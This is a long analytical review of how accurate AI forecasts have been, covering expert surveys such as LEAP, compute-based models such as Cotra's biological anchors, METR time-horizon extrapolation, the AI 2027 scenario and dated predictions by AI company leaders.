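Two of these forecasts were clearly too high. Some respondents expected SWE-Bench scores to approach 90% because companies train models to do well on it and because scores on most benchmarks climb quickly once they start to rise. Others expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading public concern, which didn't happen.

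The forecast for FrontierMath was good largely because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overreacted more. In early 2025, their median was 65.7%, and even the bottom of their middle range, 52%, was well above the final score.

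The revenue forecast was the worst. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used an OpenAI estimate from August 2024. By December, the three companies' revenue was already around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so they were slightly wider than necessary. On revenue, only 58% did. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did were probably the more careful ones.

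The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that it would do so for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The biggest error was in the last category, where respondents doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with weapons.

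People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades.

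### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most ambitious exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. It surveys 339 experts every month and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. The groups mostly gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a significant difference, not many more than the about 20 expected by chance.

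The panel's first questions were about the best score on the three original tiers of FrontierMath. Todd has since compared the forecasts with the results.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Actual score | 40% | 94% by September 2026 | Not yet due |

The forecast for 2025 was moderately low, and the longer-range forecasts were much too low. Experts also gave a score they thought AI had only a 25% chance of reaching by the end of 2030. The median answer was 93%, and AI passed it more than four years early.

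The comparison is less exact because the benchmark changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong before then, so part of the later jump may have come from better marking. A score of 94% on the corrected problems still shows that the experts' forecasts were too low.

Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, made the same mistake, though he was more bullish than most. He scored five of his own forecasts and found that three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. One of the two was for LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, where he predicted 23% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The other was for FrontierMath. Todd says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel asked only about 2025, 2027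 and 2030. If the 32% was for 2025, it was eight points too low, and his serious error was predicting 97% for 2030, a level that AI had almost reached by September 2026.

Revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may still prove too high.

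On mathematical research, the panel's forecasts were too slow, but less so than those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd put it at 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about a year after the survey. The median doesn't show that a quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030.

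The panel also provides early evidence about how quickly forecasters adjust. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the panel asked about this measure in April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

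Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more than the experts. They were the more sceptical group in 2022, but in 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that level of reliability by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. In February 2026 they also forecast when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, which tests AI against superforecasters on real questions. Their median answer was 2028, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses. By July the best systems had probably drawn level, though none was clearly ahead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

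### What the panel says about AGI

LEAP's most quoted forecast is a median date of 2050 for AGI, meaning AI that outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The 2050 date depends on a condition that people often leave out. Panelists first gave the chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then said when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact view of any one panelist.

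The experts' forecasts were widely spread, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% without that condition. Superforecasters had a slightly earlier median, 2047. None of these forecasts has been tested yet, and the panel's large errors on mathematics involved abilities that AI acquired unusually early.

Another of the panel's questions caused a dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

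Readers of the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster sees a 40% chance of unmistakably rapid progress. This forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if that happens and only 5% if it doesn't, so the expected share is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5%, or 39%. Another forecaster might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 39% of the panel will call it rapid. Both would answer 39%, although they hold very different views about the future.

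The institute accepted the point and reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Some critics also thought that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less had no accurate option. The answers still show that experts disagreed about the pace of progress, but the 23% is not an estimate of how likely the rapid scenario is.

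### Jobs and growth

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy have held up so far. Todd agreed with most forecasters that employment and GDP would not change greatly by now, and in October 2026 he judged that they had not. Such forecasts can be right even when AI improves faster than anyone expected, because firms take time to adopt new tools and total employment depends on many things besides AI.

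This was also fairly easy to predict, because a forecaster who assumed no change would have done just as well. Most of the panel's questions about jobs run to the end of 2027 or 2030. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% that earlier trends implied. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%, and it is too early to score either forecast.

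Some effects outside benchmarks did arrive faster than forecast. Panelists typically expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Together with the revenue figures, this suggests that people have bought and used AI more than forecasters expected, but that this has not yet changed the economic totals very much.

Driverless taxis will be a useful test of these forecasts because past optimism about them has proved wrong. One panelist wrote that they had always "seemed much closer than in actuality". Murphy and colleagues estimate that driverless taxis provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

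### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd's main explanation is that forecasters couldn't tell which trend to extend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. This was a reasonable choice at the time, because periods of faster growth often end. On FrontierMath, the people who relied most on the jump from o3 overestimated progress in 2025.

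He also misread low scores. Progress on a new benchmark often multiplies the score, so an advance that takes a model from 2% to 4% would, if repeated, take it to 8%, then 16%, then 32%. A forecaster who makes the natural mistake of adding two points each time would expect only 10% after the same four steps. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so a common fix is to work with the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), which can keep growing at a steady rate.

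That mistake may explain the failures on MATH, where scores started at 7%, but it can't explain the biggest miss on FrontierMath. Between April and December 2025, the best score rose from 19% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9. Over the next eight and a half months, the same growth in the odds would have raised the score to about 67%, and the same gain in percentage points would have raised it to 62%. The actual score was 94%, so progress must have sped up, unless the corrections to the benchmark account for much of the difference. Todd admits he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

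Some forecasts were too low because they started from outdated scores. LEAP told its panelists that the best FrontierMath score was 19%, measured in April 2025. By August the best score was 29%, only two points below the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. The AI Digest respondents had made a much better forecast months earlier, partly because they started from OpenAI's higher figure for o3.

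Forecasters also judged tasks by how hard people find them. Many LEAP panelists explained their low forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems by noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. That rate implies a chance of another solution of about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' median answers. The match may be a coincidence, but the typical expert seems to have expected AI to make little difference to the pace of such discoveries before 2030. More optimistic panelists noted that a computer can check a proof, which gives AI developers a clear training signal.

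Forecasters who allowed for acceleration could still overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

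## How accurate are forecasts built on trends, models and scenarios?

Most tournament forecasters start from a recent score and adjust it by intuition. Others write out a calculation or a month-by-month story, so that anyone can check each step later. Most of the dates these methods give for human-level AI have not yet arrived, but many of the inputs can already be checked. The best-known forecasting model of the early 2020s underestimated how fast AI would improve, while the best-known scenario has so far slightly overestimated it.

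### Matching the brain's computing power

In the oldest method, the forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, extends the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and finds the year when a machine of a chosen price would match that rate.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second. He started from roughly how much computing a robot needed to do the work of a retina and scaled that up to the whole brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The table covers only their hardware forecasts, graded on the speed of ordinary arithmetic.

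| Forecast | Predicted | Reached | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, supercomputer at 10¹³ | 2010 | 2002 | −8 |
| Moravec, personal computer at 10¹³ | 2030 | About 2017 | −13 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer at 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2010 | 2013 | About +3 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer at 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | Not yet | At least +6 |

Moravec underestimated how fast hardware would improve, while Kurzweil overestimated it because he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 2,000, but that is only 11 doublings, or about 16 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

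Human-level AI did not arrive when computers reached the power Moravec thought it needed. He had expected it on supercomputers by 2010, which was at least 16 years too early, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The supercomputer that passed his threshold in 2002 was used to model the climate, since nobody knew how to program it to think. The dates in two other long-standing forecasts have not yet passed: Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001.

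AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) rates this record as surprisingly good compared with what most people were saying at the time. That may be right, but the rating is based on predicted dates that match current expectations. Only one of those dates has passed, and that prediction was wrong.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, changed the question from how much computing a brain-like machine needs to run to how much it would take to train one. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she began with the brain's computing power, estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size with current methods, and adjusted for better methods in future. Human-level AI becomes affordable in the first year when

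spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ the computation needed with 2020 methods.

Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra averaged several guesses, the "anchors" of the title. Some were based on the network having to learn tasks that last seconds, and others on tasks that last years. The largest was an estimate of all the computation done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

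Her best guess was a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, with an 18% chance by 2036. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes how much the result depended on her choices. Her conservative settings gave a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while her aggressive settings gave 2040 and 45%.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and roughly doubled her probability that it would arrive by 2036, to 35%. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough to reach it, and seen AI improve surprisingly fast.

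In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander found that Cotra's model had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But she underestimated the parameter that mattered most, algorithmic progress, which is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

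GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the forecasting model's anchors averaged roughly 12 orders of magnitude more. In a simplified calculation, if effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, crossing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth assumptions | g | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 3.6 | 22 |
| Actual growth in computation, assumed algorithmic progress | 4.7 | 18 |
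| Assumed growth in computation, actual algorithmic progress | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both actual | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all of the difference. Cotra's full model gave later dates than this sketch, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. In 2025 John Crox put the actual figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which was derived from Cotra's, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

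Cotra based her 30% mainly on one study of image recognition. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match a well-known 2012 program, an improvement of about 72% a year. She lowered this rate because a narrow task with a clear benchmark is easier to optimise than general intelligence. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Even the unadjusted 72% would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

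*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that Alexander is too lenient on the model, because estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander replies to this kind of criticism that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result, though he concedes that this may have been luck. Nobody can measure how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it, so this criticism is harder to settle than the one about algorithmic progress. The 2050 median may still prove right, although some of the reasoning behind it has already failed.

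The model was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that it used a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress when it should have used a range. A range that reached 200% would have given early dates a real chance. Instead, the model put less than 10% on dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

In a comment on the review, one Astral Codex Ten reader suggested that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander doubted it, because the image-recognition study was almost the only evidence available. The reader replied that Cotra's 2022 revision shortened her timeline through about five other changes, so the model could plainly have given a different answer. A model with many uncertain inputs therefore cannot rule out a date by itself, though this is not evidence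 about Cotra's motives.

### Extending METR's time horizons

By 2025 forecasters could measure AI systems directly instead of comparing them with brains. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to how long the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, or 80% for a stricter version.

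If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches a target is d × log₂(target / current horizon). The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2029 at four months per doubling, or in late 2031 at seven.

The bigger problem is deciding how long a horizon full automation of coding requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, has asked whether it is one month or 100 years. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in spring 2028 and one of 100 working years in autumn 2031. It is also unclear whether to assume a constant doubling time. An AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the project prefers a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last.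 With Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025 unchanged, switching to steady doubling delayed the predicted date of full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

Extending the trend has worked fairly well for short-range forecasts, though the long-run average rate has underestimated growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year at the historical rate and about 6.5 times at the 2025 rate. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for a sudden leap to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The leap didn't happen, so extending the trend was a better guide than expecting one.

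The measurements have faults too. The people who set the times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set the times for the shorter ones, and the curve-fitting can occasionally lower a model's estimated horizon when the model improves. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, so in December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027.

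### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Some forecasters write a story instead of building a model. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years that he later described as almost entirely intuitive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who didn't notice the publication date might mistake the account for a slightly garbled history.

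Kokotajlo foresaw that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, that models would do better by reasoning in steps, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips to China. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already playing at a high level in 2022. His worst error was expecting AI to make propaganda so persuasive that it would split the internet into hostile camps. According to Second Thoughts, he or one of his later co-authors has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

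This is an impressive record for an essay with so many specific claims. However, the favourable judgement comes from Alexander, in a post announcing a new scenario he had helped Kokotajlo write. People also remember this essay because it turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar essays that turned out badly.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming and then its research. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task.

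Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as their scenario described, but that figure averages very different results. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what they expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

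The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The lowest category, at 17%, was the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software. One of the authors told Second Thoughts that the figure is so low mainly because they now think the initial speed-up was smaller than they had assumed.

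In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of that rise may come from the choice of questions, since the update left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. At 60%, it would do so in early 2028.

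Revenue has run well ahead of the scenario. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion, about 70% more. The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign of that. The authors also expected leading companies to have secured themselves against organised criminals and rogue employees, which they doubt has happened. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

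The authors did most of this grading themselves. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone with no connection to them, gives its own verdict on each prediction but uses their grading as one of its reference points. Much of the scenario, including everything about superintelligence, is not yet due. Those parts are harder to predict than benchmark scores, so the record so far is weak evidence of how accurate they will be.

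### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. News reports often treated the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction anyway.

The most likely year for AGI and the median year differ because AGI could arrive decades late but can't arrive in the past. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving that year, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%, and there is a 68% chance of reaching the end of 2027 without AGI.

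The details of a scenario are even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely, but gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AI develops. It would be unfair to judge the whole scenario wrong because one such detail turns out to be wrong.

When the AI Futures Project published later dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its old mode with its new median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project objected that this exaggerated the change, but admitted that it hadn't displayed the old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

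### How the authors moved their dates

These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
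| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Lifland at first forecast a late date for AGI, partly because he thought AI safety work tends to attract people who expect AGI soon. In 2022, he moved the date earlier after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Lifland cited corrections to their model and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo changed his forecast after talking to Greenblatt, who had found progress that year only somewhat faster than usual. In December the authors released a new model. With Lifland's settings, it predicted superhuman coding about five years later than the old model had. They attributed roughly two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI-assisted research. The old model had wrongly assumed that improvements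 in software don't get harder to find, and it also had a bug. Slower growth in computing and staff added a year, and so did counting the computation that experiments require. Updated settings added the last year, of which only 0.6 years came from METR's measurements of progress.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the direction of earlier revisions. It moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept METR's horizon growing quickly, so both shortened their estimates of its doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Anthropic's coding tool had also reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months of its release. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he thought necessary for full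 automation of coding from three years to one.

By August Kokotajlo and his colleagues were relying less on time horizons and more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for full automation at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The starting point is very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's employees reported a factor of 4. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time would delay full automation to 2030.

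Kokotajlo's overall median for full automation of coding was then November 2027. He was somewhat reassured that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already believed.

The largest recent change in these forecasts came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The update led them to forecast that AI will probably be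 able to replace a company's human researchers by some point in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Simpler calculations in the same update mostly point to the second half of 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own productivity points to mid-2028. The update describes its analysis of why the model failed as highly preliminary. It also cites METR's report, which concerns a single company, as its biggest influence.

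### Responsiveness or instability?

On a favourable reading, the authors did what forecasters should do. They revised their forecasts both earlier and later, published their reasons and sometimes said in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow, and wrote that continued fast progress would bring his dates forward. Progress stayed fast, and he moved his date earlier in April.

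On an unfavourable reading, the dates depend heavily on modelling choices that can change at any time. Most of the five-year shift in the December 2025 model came from rethinking the calculation, so it could have happened without any news about AI. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one was also a judgement, and it brings the date forward by about six months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. Under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster who had compared views with the authors said that their own views "aren't that stable on reflection".

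The order of Kokotajlo's revisions gives a rough test of whether he uses his evidence fully. Forecasters who do so shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. From February 2025, he moved his median later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If each direction were equally likely every time, seven revisions would change direction at most once about 11% of the time. This hints that he adjusts too slowly rather than overreacting to news. But seven revisions are very few, and a median tends to drift later anyway as time passes without AGI.

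The forecasts moved later in 2025 largely because of repairs to the model, and earlier in 2026 more because of evidence, some of it from one company. Neither change is alarming given the stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. A median can move by several years within a range that wide without contradicting the earlier forecast, so a planner should look at the range first.

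## What have company leaders and prominent sceptics predicted, and who was right?

Company leaders make the best-known predictions about AI, usually in interviews and rarely with probabilities. Their short-term predictions have mostly come true late or not at all, but a few were much more accurate than those of academic researchers and expert panels. Sceptics have generally been right that AI would not match people at everything within a year, but wrong when they declared that progress had stopped or that a particular advance was out of reach.

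### What the leaders predicted

The table covers dated statements by AI companies, their leaders, and two other prominent figures, Geoffrey Hinton and Eric Schmidt. "Late" means the event happened after the deadline.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder, 2011 | Even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Hinton, neural-network pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
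| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 2030 or later | Too vague |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | None | Too vague |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
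| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed in general, late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI equal to Nobel laureates in many fields | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Due in weeks, not met |
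| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Due in weeks, not met |
| Schmidt, former head of Google, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians, "likely" | July 2026 | Late by about two months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Met, the second part two years ahead |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI that invents deep scientific hypotheses | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
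| Altman, 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Headcount is an odd test of a claim about performance, since hospitals could employ more radiologists even if software read scans better. But the increase does refute the assumption behind Hinton's advice, that software would replace radiologists.

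Musk has repeatedly pushed back his date for superhuman AI. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. A year later he promised digital superintelligence by the end of 2026, according to jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. On 31 August 2026 he predicted AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, objects that this is the old prediction with a new date. The latest prediction is narrower because it leaves out physical work, but the criticism is mostly fair, since the wait Musk predicted shrank only from 20 months to 16 over a period of 28 months.

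Altman's statements are harder to grade. In September 2024 he said only that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which could mean early 2030 (two thousand days) or 2038 (five thousand). Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* restates this as a claim that AGI is "a few thousand days away", which replaces superintelligence with AGI and leaves out that he called it only a possibility. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are so open-ended that nobody can check them in the present. That describes Altman's prediction well, but not those of Musk or Anthropic, whose dates are close enough to check.

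The claim about agents has a clear deadline but a loose standard for success. By the end of 2025, coding agents were writing a large part of the software at some AI companies, while most other firms had changed little. AI Forecast Ledger counts the claim as a miss, but a lenient grader could note that Altman wrote "may" and spoke only of the first agents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry was over-predicting. In October 2025 he said that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate than the year of agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

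Legg's forecast has the opposite problem. It is precise, but no outcome can count for or against it, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not human-level AI arrives by 2028. Still, Legg has kept to the same year instead of pushing it back as time passed, and in 2025 he remarked that it now meant a 50% chance within three years.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, operate any interface a person uses for digital work, reason alone for hours, days or weeks, and can interact with the physical world. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI in 2025.

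The submission credited this forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei again allowed more time, predicting such systems in two, three or "maybe four years" with 70% or 80% confidence. That range ends in early 2029, two years after the company's official date.

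The standard is also less demanding than it may sound. One of jessicata's readers pointed out that it covers tasks a Nobel laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas prize-winning discoveries take years. By December 2026, AI had passed that level in mathematics. For the official forecast to come true, it would still have to do the same in most other disciplines within a few months.

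Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over the previous three years the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted how far it would go in coding. An error of that size is small for a forecast made a decade ahead, but for a forecast of two to four years it could be as long as the predicted wait.

### Leaders who were too cautious, or nearly right

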